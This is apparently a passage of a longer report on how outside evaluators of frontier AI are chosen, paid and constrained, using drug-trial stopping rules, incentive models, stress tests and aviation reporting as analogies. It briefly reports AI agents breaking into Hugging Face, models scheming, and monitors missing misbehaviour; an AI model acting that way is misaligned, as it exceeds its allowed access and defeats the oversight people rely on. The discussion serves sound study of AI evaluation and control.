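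ILLUMINATE's limit for deaths was much easier to reach early in the trial than O'Brien and Fleming's would have been. Because the board applied it every month, the overall chance of a false alarm was also higher than 1%. This was reasonable, because the FDA considers it usually appropriate to stop a trial on less proof of harm than of benefit. Continuing to test a harmful drug kills volunteers, which is worse than losing money and perhaps a useful treatment by mistakenly stopping a harmless one.

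### Why early results exaggerate

Even when a trial stops for a good reason, its result tends to be too extreme. With 133 deaths in ILLUMINATE, the trial could reach the limit only if at least 82 were in the torcetrapib group, 1.6 times as many as in the other group. If the drug really increased deaths by 30%, any trial that stopped at that point would have reported an increase of at least 60%.

Bassler and colleagues (2010), in *Stopping Randomized Trials Early for Benefit and Estimation of Treatment Effects*, measured this exaggeration for treatments that seemed to work. They compared 91 trials that had stopped early for benefit with 424 trials on the same questions that had not stopped early. On average, the relative risk in the stopped trials was 0.71 times that in the others. If a treatment cut the risk of some event by 20% in the completed trials, it would typically appear to cut it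 by 43% in the stopped ones. The gap was widest in trials with fewer than 500 events, and formal stopping rules did not remove it.

The comparison probably makes the bias look somewhat larger than it is. Trials with lucky results are more likely to stop early, so unlucky results are slightly overrepresented among the trials that run to completion. Even so, a limit that is good for deciding when to stop is a poor guide to the size of an effect. Barter and colleagues' final estimate was a 58% increase in the risk of death with torcetrapib (95% confidence interval 14% to 119%). The true increase could easily be nearer the bottom of that range, though that would not have been a reason to continue the trial.

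### Testing one AI model after another

An AI developer that tests each new version of a model faces a similar problem of repeated looks. Suppose the threshold is 50 correct answers out of 100, and ten successive versions each have a true accuracy of 40%. Each version has about a 2.7% chance of reaching the threshold by luck. If the results are independent, the chance that at least one version reaches it is about 24%. As with the re-marking of exams, a developer could guard against this by writing down its testing plan before it sees any scores.

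O'Brien and Fleming's limits would be a poor model for such a plan. They were designed for repeated checks on one unchanging drug, whereas each AI model is different and usually more capable than the last. If a model crosses the limit on the tenth test, the change may be real, and averaging that score with the first nine would hide it. Very strict early limits also reduce false alarms but make missed dangers more likely. Capability tests already tend to miss abilities, so the looser standard that drug trials use for harm is a better match.

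A model's score when it crosses a threshold is probably exaggerated too, because some of it is likely to be luck. Its next score is therefore likely to be lower, even if its true ability is above the threshold. The developer should judge the crossing by the rule it wrote down, and use new questions to estimate how capable the model is. Otherwise, it could mistake a lower second score for proof that the first result was wrong.

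Keeping an AI developer from seeing the results would be much harder. Pfizer could not tell which pill the patients who died had been taking, but the developer has the model and can test it whenever it likes. An outside committee could keep its questions and scores private, but the developer's staff would still learn a lot from using the model. An outside team may also need the staff's help with elicitation. The FDA's approach of letting the sponsor's experts advise without seeing the comparison would only partly solve this problem.

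A capability test also has no outcome as clear as death. ILLUMINATE measured the harm itself, in two groups that differed only by chance and by the drug. AI evaluators can measure only performance on substitute tasks, as if the trial's board had seen only cholesterol readings. The closest equivalent is a laboratory trial in which some novices attempt a task with a model's help and others without it. A developer could have an independent committee oversee such a trial, with limits and dates fixed in advance, but it would still be slow.

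The finding that torcetrapib increased deaths also destroyed most of the drug's commercial value. An AI model's ability to find unknown software flaws makes it dangerous, but may also make it worth more to customers. An AI developer that received a similar recommendation would therefore have more reason than Pfizer to refuse it.

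## Who chooses, pays and publishes the outside evaluators of AI

AI developers choose their outside evaluators, just as Pfizer hired the board for its drug trial. The developers often see an evaluator's report before the public does. In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to let a few evaluators work inside their offices. Under the announced terms, no finding by an evaluator automatically stops a release.

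### From favours to formal agreements

According to *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, METR at first had no formal agreements with AI companies or guaranteed access to their models, but Anthropic, OpenAI and others gave it some non-public access and computing credits for its research. When METR tested GPT-4, as part of an organisation named ARC, it warned that it would need to test the final version and do its own fine-tuning to judge the model reliably. OpenAI therefore had a large say in how thoroughly METR could test the model.

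Outside evaluators had better terms by early 2026. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), and METR thanked them for giving it more non-public information and editorial independence than outside evaluators had previously had. For its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), METR's staff could use five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version of a Risk Report.

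After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, two METR employees and a researcher from another non-profit investigated at OpenAI's offices. They had only two days at first and six in all, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI, but the investigators themselves acknowledged the limits of their work. They had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement and reliability they considered "significantly worse" than those of human researchers.

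In September, Dario Amodei promised that Anthropic would bring in *embedded evaluators*, outsiders who work inside a developer with access comparable to an employee's. They could observe training, talk to staff and examine how the company builds and deploys its models, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Sam Altman made the same promise for OpenAI.

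The companies then had to settle who would control publication. On 22 September OpenAI issued principles for outside assessors. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reports that one principle is that the company should have time to fix a problem before the assessor publishes it. This is sensible when a report describes a way round a safeguard, but a developer could also release the model during the delay. In October, in *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, Reuters repeated its earlier report that both companies had sought significant control over what reviewers could publish because they were worried about their trade secrets. A person familiar with the talks said that Anthropic had since become more open.

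### What the evaluators may see and publish

Anthropic is developing three tiers of access for outside evaluators. Evaluators in the first tier carry out narrow investigations and need the company's approval to publish. Those in the second get more information and can publish without approval, though Anthropic can require redactions. Those in the third also get access like an employee's. METR is in the third tier, and SecureBio, the biosecurity organisation that helped xAI write its test questions, is in the first.

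On 16 November, OpenAI announced pilots with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describe some of the terms, and Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) quotes others.

| Evaluator | Access | Developer's control over publication |
|---|---|---|
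| METR at Anthropic | Six people with roughly the access of Anthropic's risk assessment teams, but no customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture | No veto; Anthropic can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR can question publicly |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | Review of the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the August Risk Report | Anthropic must approve publication |
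| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months; selected models, training data, test results and monitoring records | OpenAI may request redactions, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks from early December; a handful of models, selected internal tests and past transcripts | OpenAI sees the report first and may request redactions; no results on models that it uses only internally |

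METR has narrower terms at OpenAI than at Anthropic. It will study one training run, OpenAI's largest so far, and look for misbehaviour that the company's tests and monitors may have missed. It can set its own priorities within the access OpenAI has agreed to. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that this was less than METR had proposed.

Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will report mainly to OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. He also cites a press report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal suggests that Goodfire's owners care about more than money, but the company still has a reason to stay on good terms with a client that might want to buy it.

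OpenAI has kept a good deal of control over conversations with its staff. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that only two of the four groups seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages. If an employee OpenAI has not approved contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Apollo can publish what employees say only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, though it may tell readers when OpenAI has refused to confirm something. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet.

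Some employees may still be reluctant to talk. Before it announced these pilots, OpenAI dismissed three people for breaking its rules on sensitive information. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of them believe they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this. One of the two, Mikita Balesni, wrote that his former colleagues were afraid to speak. Their silence would matter because staff would know about selective reruns that an outsider might miss in the final figures.

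### Who pays

Transluce and its staff take no money from OpenAI, but OpenAI supplies computing, equipment and desks. OpenAI must approve each Transluce employee who takes part, and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest.

Anthropic has discussed pilots in which non-profits would use their own funding. But it pays Accenture, a consulting firm whose AI business, Faculty, is to evaluate its models. Anthropic and Accenture already run a joint business group under a partnership they announced in December 2025. According to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude*, Anthropic's evaluators are supposed to be independent of the company, for instance by holding no shares in it and receiving no funding from it. Accenture does not seem to fit that description. In an open letter, a group of evaluators argued that embedded evaluators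 should have no other significant business with the developers they assess.

Government institutes, such as Britain's AI Security Institute and CAISI in the United States, avoid this conflict because taxpayers fund them. They still depend on a developer's cooperation where testing is voluntary.

### Reasons to reassure and reasons to alarm

An evaluator that takes no fee can still lose something by displeasing a developer. Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow their pilot with a more complete assessment in early 2027, but they have not settled the details. In the toy model, the risk of losing that second assessment would be part of $D$, what the evaluator loses by reporting an unwelcome finding.

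Nobody has shown that Transluce or any other AI evaluator has softened a finding to keep its access. OpenAI's first assessments also have lower stakes than a threshold decision, because they cover alignment and safeguards, and the assessors do not decide whether a model is High or Critical.

Leicht, in *The AI Eval Political Economy*, worries about the opposite pressure. The press and social media reward findings that a model can do something new and frightening, which gives evaluators a reason to choose tests that may produce them. Knowing how frequently a model misbehaves would often be more useful, but a model that schemes 1% of the time makes almost as good a headline as one that schemes 50% of the time. Developers can benefit too, because evidence that a model can hack or scheme also suggests that it is powerful. They can encourage such findings through the access they grant and the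 results they feature when they release a model.

Alarming results are good publicity for a developer only while they have no consequences for it. If they triggered an automatic pause, the developer would face months of delay and no longer want them, but an evaluator that gains attention from alarm still would.

Leicht also thinks the way evaluators are funded creates a political problem. Many share funders with policy groups that campaign to give evaluations a larger role, so opponents can accuse those groups of lobbying for their sister organisations' income. He gives the example of Dan Hendrycks, who helped to draft SB 1047, a Californian AI safety bill, while he was involved with Gray Swan, a company that sells evaluations. Hendrycks's conflict of interest eventually ended, but Leicht thinks it had already driven away a lot of political support.

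He proposes for-profit evaluators that are less attached to a cause, hired by parties with no stake in the evaluation business, such as government institutes or civil society groups. He also wants evaluations to lead to a clear recommendation, anywhere from "don't release this at all" to release without limits. At present, he argues, evaluators publish worrying results, the developer releases the model anyway, and sceptics can later point out that nothing happened. A recommendation would put the evaluator on record, which in the toy model would raise $s$, the chance that someone exposes a false alarm.

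Leicht's examples and reasoning make the pressure towards alarm plausible, but they don't show how strong it is, and he has no data on how evaluators choose their tests. He was also writing when OpenAI's o1, a model from 2024, was a current example.

### Paying for catches, or paying unless something slips through

A government could pay evaluators itself, but the effect would depend largely on what it paid them for. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2023), in *Both Eyes Open*, modelled a market in which the government sets safety targets and every AI company must hire a private regulator to show that the company meets them.

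The regulator first chooses whether to work carefully, which costs 1 unit and catches an unsafe company 60% of the time, or carelessly, which costs nothing and catches none. The companies see this choice and then decide whether to develop AI safely. A company that skips safety precautions moves faster, but if the regulator catches it, it has to slow down to half the speed of a safe company, a penalty similar to an automatic pause but milder.

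Bova and colleagues compare two ways of paying the regulator. A *bounty* pays it only when it catches unsafe behaviour. A *vigilant incentive* pays it by default, but the government takes the money back if the regulator misses something it should have caught. With a payment of 1.2 units, the regulator's expected profit is as follows.

| How companies behave | Bounty, careful work | Bounty, careless work | Vigilant, careful work | Vigilant, careless work |
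|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always safe | −1.00 | 0 | 0.20 | 1.20 |
| Always unsafe | −0.28 | 0 | −0.57 | 0 |
| Safe only if the regulator is careful | −1.00 | 0 | 0.20 | 0 |

If companies behave well only when a competent regulator is watching, a careful regulator under the bounty deters them all, catches nobody and loses 1 unit. It does better by giving up, and the companies then become unsafe again. Under the vigilant incentive, only a careless regulator has to return its payment.

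The researchers then simulated 50 regulators and 50 companies that tended to copy whoever was doing better. With bounties, regulators stopped investing and companies behaved as though there were no regulators. With vigilant incentives, many regulators became careful, though not all stayed careful. Payments that were too high also slowed companies down when faster development would have benefited society.

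This result depends on the government discovering every miss. Suppose instead that it discovers only a fraction $d$ of them. Against companies that behave only when watched, a careless regulator then keeps its payment $g$ with probability $1-d$, while a careful one always keeps it but spends 1 unit. Careful work pays better if $g - 1 > g(1-d)$, which means

$$g > \frac{1}{d}.$$

A payment of 1.2 times the extra cost of careful work is enough only if the government finds more than 83% of the regulators' misses. If it finds 10%, it must pay more than ten times that cost. Bova and colleagues accept that the vigilant incentive needs a government able to monitor AI companies independently, so in effect someone must check the regulators' work.

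They also warn that a bounty tempts regulators to exaggerate or invent unsafe behaviour, especially when companies are behaving well and there is little to catch. Reputation can create the same temptation for evaluators if they win future business by being known for catching dangerous models, which is close to Leicht's complaint about headlines.

The model shows how a payment rule could fail, but it includes no data on real evaluators. It assumes that regulators care only about profit and that companies can see exactly how careful a regulator is. It also leaves out collusion, although Bova and colleagues expect that if companies set the price, they would pay more to regulators they thought would judge them favourably.

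### A simulated market for test scores

Dave, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem*, built a more elaborate simulation. Language models played six developers, a regulator and four kinds of funder over 40 monthly rounds, while fixed rules governed the customers and the press.

The main study examined the effect of evaluators keeping their tests private. In the runs with language models, this brought scores closer to customers' satisfaction on ten of 13 benchmarks but further from it on the other three. On a clinical benchmark, for example, the private version put less weight on medical knowledge and more on general reasoning, which the developers were already good at, so scores rose without the models becoming more useful to customers. Somebody therefore has to check that the private questions measure the same thing as the public ones.

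In a small side experiment on conflicts of interest, Dave and colleagues made the evaluator a company that charged developers for each model they submitted. Developers could submit up to ten versions a round, with only the best score counting, and paying customers got early information about how new benchmarks would be scored. The experiment was run twice with language models, and both times the gap between scores and satisfaction widened slightly, by about 0.01 on average.

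If the noise in a test is normally distributed, keeping only the best of ten scores for equally good models inflates the result by about 1.5 standard deviations on average. In one real case, Meta privately tested 27 versions of its models on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking, before it released Llama 4.

The simulation is very weak evidence about evaluators, though. The researchers built in the rule that only the best score counts, so they came close to assuming a wider gap. The evaluator never has to choose between reporting honestly and keeping a paying client, and no score stops a release. The experiment's results on charging for submissions are also tentative and conflict with each other. Charging made the market less concentrated in the two runs with language models, but seemed to make it more concentrated in 30 runs with simple decision rules.

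Using language models to play organisations is another problem, because the models may repeat patterns from their training data and might make different decisions if prompted differently. A model playing an investment committee also doesn't risk losing a job or disappointing colleagues. Dave and colleagues present their results as hypotheses for others to test and do not claim to predict real markets.

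### How the remedies compare with Gujarat's

Unlike the reformed audits in Gujarat, none of the arrangements that Anthropic and OpenAI have announced assigns evaluators at random. Few groups are qualified, and they have different specialities, so a lottery for each assessment might have only one or two entrants. A neutral body could still choose the evaluators, but under these arrangements the developers choose them.

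A non-profit that uses its own money is a little more independent of the developer because it does not need the developer's fee, but it does depend on donors, who may have their own views about AI. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that the field still lacked a viable business model.

The AI Evaluator Forum, a group that sets standards for this work, has proposed minimum conditions for independent evaluation, called AEF-1. They cover access to models, payment that depends on the outcome, and when evaluators should withdraw because of a conflict of interest. Transluce will use them to document the conditions of its pilot. The protocols in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* also cover conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods. Rules like these can stop a developer from openly paying for a favourable result, but the developer can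 still choose not to invite a critical evaluator back.

The pilots include something like back-checks of the developer's own evaluators. METR will look for failures that OpenAI's monitors missed, and Transluce will examine how well OpenAI's alignment tests detect problems such as deception. But OpenAI decides what they can check, rather than having it selected at random. It still makes sense for METR to examine the largest training run, which may well be the most dangerous. No one has announced a plan for a second team to repeat the outside evaluators' work.

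Repeating an evaluation might not settle much. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very hard to ensure test results mean much outside the test's particular settings. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford University, added that results vary for more reasons as systems become more complex.

The clearest progress is in freedom to publish. On 14 October METR proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about redactions and limits on access. The next day Anthropic announced terms that meet at least part of this proposal. Transluce will report what access it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how that affected its conclusions. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will get the unredacted report.

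However, the ban on publishing results about internal-only models applies when a warning would be most useful. If Transluce found a serious problem in a model that OpenAI had not yet released, it could tell the company and the board committee, but not the public. An automatic pause is meant to work before release, so outsiders would have no independent way to tell whether one should have begun.

The White House accord of 29 September commits companies to less than these pilots already offer. Executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceXAI signed it, agreeing that their companies would monitor what their systems can do and whether those systems follow human intentions, and would work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator". The accord is voluntary, and CNBC found that it was still undecided who would fund the evaluators, what access they would have and to whom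 they would report. OpenAI has already counted its November pilots towards its commitments under the accord, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. A developer can apparently claim to be meeting its pledge by using evaluators it chose, on terms it negotiated with them.

Lawmakers in Illinois (SB 315) and California (SB 813 and AB 1405) have also taken up outside auditing of AI. Unlike a voluntary pledge, a law could stop a developer from skipping an evaluation or ending an inconvenient agreement with an evaluator. But it would not by itself make the evaluator independent. Gujarat's audits were compulsory even before they were reformed, and the auditors were still not independent.

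## Choosing what the threshold sets off

Two ways to get honest findings are to make evaluators more independent and to change what a finding sets off. In the toy model, an evaluator declares a crossing only if $p > D/(qF)$, where $D$ is the loss from declaring one and depends largely on what the crossing triggers. But every alternative to a full stop creates a new way to distort the result, and some alternatives would let more dangerous models through.

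### Responding less to a figure that people can manipulate

It sounds wasteful to promise in advance to make less use of evidence. Frankel and Kartik (2019), in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, show why it can pay. In their model, a decision-maker wants her response to match some true quantity $\eta$, such as the quality of a website she is ranking. She sees only a figure $x$, which people can push up, and they push harder the more her response depends on it. Some are better at this than others, so she cannot just subtract a standard amount. In the simplest version,

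$$x = \eta + \beta\gamma \quad\text{and}\quad y = \beta x,$$

where $\gamma$ is a person's skill at gaming the figure and $\beta$ is how strongly her response $y$ depends on it. If $\eta$ and $\gamma$ are uncorrelated, each with a mean of zero and a variance of one, her average squared error is

$$(1-\beta)^2 + \beta^4.$$

The term $(1-\beta)^2$ comes from responding too weakly to the truth, and $\beta^4$ comes from gaming.

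| How she chooses $\beta$ | $\beta$ | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores the figure | 0 | 1.00 |
| Assumes that nobody games it | 1 | 1.00 |
| Keeps adjusting to the gaming until her rule fits the figures it produces | 0.68 | 0.32 |
| Commits in advance to the best rule | 0.59 | 0.29 |

Taking the figures at face value is no better here than ignoring them. Committing to 0.59 works better than committing to 0.68 because people game a weaker rule less, so the decision-maker gets better information. If gaming were twice as effective, the best value would fall to about 0.42.

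The promise is hard to keep because, once she has committed to $\beta = 0.59$, the figures become reliable enough that she would like to raise $\beta$ to 0.74. If people expect her to do so, they will game the figures more. A regulator that promised a mild consequence would likewise be tempted to impose a harsher one after receiving an honest and alarming report. Evaluators would speak freely only if they believed the regulator would keep its promise.

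Frankel and Kartik study responses that rise in a straight line, whereas an automatic pause jumps from no effect to full effect at the threshold. No response can be steeper than that, so their reasoning suggests more gaming at the threshold, but they do not prove this for pauses. Their decision-maker also cares equally about errors in both directions, while an AI regulator would usually fear a missed danger more than a false alarm.

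A decision to approve or reject is closer to the AI case. For such decisions, *Test Design under Falsification* (Perez-Richet and Skreta, 2022) finds that the best test sets a stricter standard than the decision-maker needs, yet sometimes approves candidates that fall short of what she needs.

Suppose, for example, that approval is worth 10 to a developer, and that making an unsafe model appear to meet the standard costs 7. If an honest bad result means certain rejection, the developer gains 3 by faking. If an honest bad result has a 30% chance of approval, the developer gains nothing by faking. If the standard is raised until faking costs 9, a 10% chance is enough to remove the gain. Some models that are safe enough will then miss the standard, and their developers will exaggerate to pass. The test's design allows for this exaggeration, which Perez-Richet and Skreta call "productive".

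Nobody should release unsafe models by lottery, but partial approval, such as access for a few vetted customers, might give a developer a similar reason to accept an honest bad result.

### Smaller steps and earlier warnings

Graded safeguards apply this idea by requiring more protection as capability rises. In the toy model, an evaluator never declares a crossing if its side loses 22 by declaring it and expects to lose at most 20 by hiding it. Suppose the rule replaces the full stop with five steps, such as closer monitoring or fewer users, and the evaluator's side loses 4.4 at each step. If hiding a crossing at any step still carries an expected penalty of 20, the evaluator declares once it is 22% confident of a crossing.

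However, the penalty for a false report may also be smaller when the step it avoids is small. If the penalty also shrinks to a fifth, the evaluator will again never declare the threshold crossed. Grading the consequence therefore works best when the penalty for a false report stays the same, however minor the step it avoids.

Grading the response also creates more thresholds that a result can fall just short of. American bank law sorts banks into five capital categories, and banks could still delay dropping to a lower one by recognising losses late. A series of modest steps may also never lead to a pause, because each new safeguard gives people a reason to argue that the next one is unnecessary.

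Since the summer of 2026, OpenAI has made its decisions in stages, according to how widely people use a model. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes three stages: research in sealed-off environments, use by employees and release to customers. A model must pass a safety review to move to the next stage. If it fails, it stays at its current stage, which disrupts less than stopping all work on it. But OpenAI conducts the reviews itself and has to decide whether the protections as a whole are sufficient, which leaves plenty of room for judgement.

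If the stop applies only to public release, the developer can keep using the model internally. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) argues that internal use can itself pose unacceptable risks, and that thieves could steal a model even if nobody is using it. It calls for earlier tests and for forecasts of a model's abilities before training. *Beware delaying public deployment* warns against holding back a release without also delaying development and internal use. Its examples include Claude Mythos, which Anthropic had by then kept from the public for four months. A release-only trigger lowers $D$, because the developer keeps much of the model's value, but it also means that few outsiders can examine the model.

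Early-warning margins, such as Google DeepMind's alert thresholds, let evaluators report the first finding with little consequence, but people then argue about how wide the margin should be. A wide margin produces warnings long before there is any danger, and people may learn to ignore them. With a narrow one, the developer is unprepared when the finding matters and has as much reason as before to avoid it.

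### Counting doubt as a crossing

Under most triggers, the developer can continue if the evaluator finds nothing. Barnett and Thiergart's proposal would reverse the burden of proof, so that failing to rule out a capability counts as crossing the threshold. Anthropic and OpenAI adopted this rule for themselves when they activated safeguards as a precaution.

Ruling a capability out takes a lot of testing. Suppose evaluators want to be 95% confident that a model succeeds at a dangerous task less than 1% of the time. If the attempts are independent, they need 299 failures in a row, because

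$$0.99^{299} \approx 0.05.$$

Evaluators need only 59 failures to show that the rate is below 5%, so accepting 5% as rare enough cuts the work by four-fifths. Even 299 failures are evidence only about the task and the elicitation that the evaluators used.

An evaluator's incentive to overlook a capability therefore becomes an incentive to accept weak proof that it is absent. The rule also helps evaluators who benefit from raising alarm, because "we cannot rule it out" is nearly impossible to refute.

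Whether the rule is wise depends mostly on what it triggers. Anthropic could tolerate it when doubt meant switching on safeguards it had already built. If the rule instead required stopping for years, it would amount to a ban that nobody had openly voted for, and the people bound by it would try to weaken the meaning of "rule out".

### Hiding the questions or the line

Developers cannot train a model on questions they have never seen. Bank regulators have considered a similar problem with stress tests, which estimate how a bank would fare in a crisis. *Model Secrecy and Stress Tests* (Leitner and Williams, 2023) examines whether regulators should show banks the models behind these estimates. Banks that see the models can choose assets that look safe in them but are not. If regulators keep the models secret, though, banks may avoid socially useful investments for fear of failing the test.

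The regulator can reduce that fear by making the secret test easier. Even so, Leitner and Williams find that some disclosure may be best, for instance when banks have a high appetite for risk or when a shortage of capital does little harm. In their theory, the regulator has to weigh the harm secrecy does against the gaming that disclosure allows.

An AI developer that cannot predict which biology questions will count against it might make its model refuse harmless ones. Secret questions are also hard for outsiders to criticise, so a badly designed test could stay in use for years. If the developer hosts the model, it may be able to read the questions as the evaluators send them, and they would then be secret only the first time they are used.

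None of this restrains a reluctant evaluator, who has to know the questions to run the test. Hiding the threshold from the graders might help. New York's teachers could add exactly the marks a pupil needed because they had the conversion chart. If the people grading a model's answers did not know how many marks it needed, or what the other graders had given, they could not aim just below the threshold. They could still mark harshly throughout if they suspected that a high total would stop a product. An independent group could catch this by slipping in answers that it had already graded.

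The threshold cannot be kept secret from everyone, because developers need to know when to have their safeguards ready. If the test is famous, graders will see any threshold that is published. A regulator could instead publish the capability it fears and keep private which scores indicate that capability until grading is finished.

### A pause that everyone shares

Much of what a developer loses by pausing comes from rivals who carry on. In 2023 Alaga and Schuett, in *Coordinated pausing*, proposed a scheme in which they would stop too:

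1. Evaluators test the most advanced models for dangerous capabilities.
2. If a model fails, its developer stops training it, pauses work on similar models, restricts access to any already released and withholds related research.
3. The other developers learn of the failure and do the same with their own similar models.
4. The developer contains the model, and investigators find out why it failed and what would make it safer.
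5. Work resumes when the model meets a safety threshold, which may be stricter than the one that stopped it.

A pause is less likely to end by chance if the model must score well below the pause threshold to resume. Suppose a model with a true accuracy of 55% takes a 100-question test and must pause if it gets 50 or more right. A retest would end the pause by chance about 13% of the time if the model only had to score below 50, but about 0.1% of the time if it had to score below 40.

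The scheme comes in four versions, and they differ mainly in who can make a developer stop.

| Version | Who runs the tests | What makes developers pause | Who lets them resume |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Developers or outsiders | Public pressure | Each developer |
| Pausing agreement | An auditor | A contract with penalties | The developers together |
| Mutual auditor | One auditor for all of them | Agreements with that auditor | The auditor |
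| Legal requirement | An auditor | A regulator with power to fine | The regulator |

Alaga and Schuett like voluntary pausing least, partly because developers could, deliberately or not, run their tests so that models stay below the threshold. A contract is stronger, but a developer could still pay the penalty and continue without pausing. Alaga and Schuett find the mutual auditor particularly promising because it might be useful and achievable. They leave it to lawyers to decide whether agreements among competitors would break antitrust law, though they expect separate agreements with a third party to avoid the problem.

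In the toy model, suppose a developer that pauses alone loses 22 units, 16 of them from falling behind. If everyone pauses, $D$ drops to 6, and an evaluator facing an expected penalty of 20 declares at 30% confidence instead of never. A shared pause lowers $D$ while keeping the full stop, which graded steps give up, but it works only if rivals do stop.

It also gives every other developer a stake in the finding. Four companies might press the auditor to reconsider instead of one. If there is only one auditor, clients have nowhere else to go, so it is fairly well protected from losing one of them, but not from clients who complain together. Alaga and Schuett note, however, that where developers use different auditors, a lagging developer might want to trigger a pause to catch up. An auditor could check for this by running the same tests on the leader's model before stopping everyone.

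The definition of a "similar" model would also come under pressure, because it determines who else has to stop and the proposal leaves it open. So would the condition that everyone take part. *Same Song, New Ticker*, from the sceptical newsletter Tech Trenches, dismissed an earlier conditional pledge by Anthropic as one "that never has to be kept", since some rival would always refuse. That is too cynical about pledges in general, but it fairly describes pledges that nobody can verify or enforce.

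### A wait that ignores the score

A fixed testing period removes the link between the score and the delay. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026), posted on the forum LessWrong on 11 November, proposes such a period. A developer would send an auditor a hash, a short fingerprint of a model's exact weights. The developer could then use that version only for safety testing until a set number of days had passed. The period would start at 10 days and might rise to 90, because some problems take longer to find, such as those that appear over long tasks or among many cooperating agents.

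The developer could keep training the model during the wait. annawang gives two reasons. If the wait blocked training, developers would submit fewer versions for testing, since each one would delay training. Delaying training would also create an overhang, a stock of better methods that could produce a sudden jump in ability once training resumed. The auditor could permit early use of a named version in an emergency, for instance to counter a model that was already causing damage.

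The wait is the same whatever the tests find, so more thorough testing does not lengthen it. The remaining pressure is on whether a model has to wait at all. The rule applies to a family of models once any version is "substantially more capable" than the last model to complete its wait, so a developer has a reason to understate the improvement. annawang would penalise a developer that wrongly claimed an exemption. A developer also could not avoid the rule by splitting a large improvement into several small ones, because each model is compared with the last one that waited and the small gains would add up.

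*Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* quotes the European Union's Code of Practice as treating "at least 20 business days" as appropriate for most evaluation methods. This guarantees evaluators time but does not by itself hold back internal use. It would be a demanding standard in practice. Among then-recent models in that comparison, GPT-5 appeared to have the longest documented access. METR received it four weeks before release and tested it for about three weeks.

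The 60- to 90-day wait that Amodei has called for would cover only the use of new models to improve later ones. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, tested such a wait in a forecasting model built by the AI Futures Project. In the model, a 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by about four months, and Anthropic's own 14-day wait delayed it by 37 days. The effect is small because researchers keep working with the best model they already have, which is only slightly worse. The result depends on one speculative model of AI progress, but the reasoning is sound. A wait that barely slows developers puts little pressure on evaluators, but it also does little to delay superintelligence.

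Outsiders would struggle to check a wait that a company imposes on itself. Tech Trenches points out that Anthropic's wait exempts safety research and that the company decides which research qualifies. Filing a hash with an auditor would establish when the wait began, but the auditor would still need to see how staff used the model.

*Dwarkesh on public model release* (AdamYedidia, 2026) describes the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's stricter variant, in which the clock starts only when the public gets the model. Patel argues that a company that fears what users might do with a model should certainly not let that model build its successor. The variant would prevent developers from keeping their best models to themselves. But it would put more pressure on the people who test models before release, because each day they delayed the release would also delay the next generation.

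A wait alone does nothing about what the tests reveal. In Frankel and Kartik's terms, it sets $\beta$ to zero, which removes the incentive to distort the results because nobody acts on them. Someone must still decide what to do if the tests go badly, and evaluators who expect a stop will feel the same pressure as before, though they will at least have had time to investigate.

### Reporting without a penalty

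American aviation goes furthest in protecting people who report. In 1975 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which licenses pilots and can suspend them, invited them to report their own mistakes. Many did not trust it, so in 1976 NASA, which has no power over pilots, began to collect the reports instead. NASA removes names and other identifying details before sharing anything. If the FAA learns of a violation in another way, it generally waives the penalty for a pilot who reported within ten days, as long as the mistake was not deliberate. The protection does not cover crimes or accidents.

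The Aviation Safety Reporting System has received well over a million reports, and NASA uses them to warn airports, airlines and manufacturers about hazards. The volume is good evidence that people report more readily to a body that cannot punish them, but weaker evidence that the system made flying safer, because flying became safer for many other reasons over the same decades.

The protection also skews which mistakes get reported. Pilots have an extra reason to report a mistake if they suspect a controller noticed it, and may not bother if they are sure nobody did. NASA therefore warns against using the number of reports to estimate how often something happens.

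Anthropic relied on similar reasoning when it removed the pause and began publishing Risk Reports. But a pilot reports an event that is over, so excusing the pilot puts no aircraft in danger. An AI developer that reports a dangerous capability still has the dangerous model. It therefore makes sense to waive the penalty for reporting but keep the safeguards.

The aviation system would suit individual evaluators better than it would suit companies. A tester could tell a neutral body that a team had rerun a test until the score looked right, without risking their job or halting a product. Enough such reports might show which tests people were manipulating. The body would have to remove identifying details, which is harder when only a few people work on a particular test.

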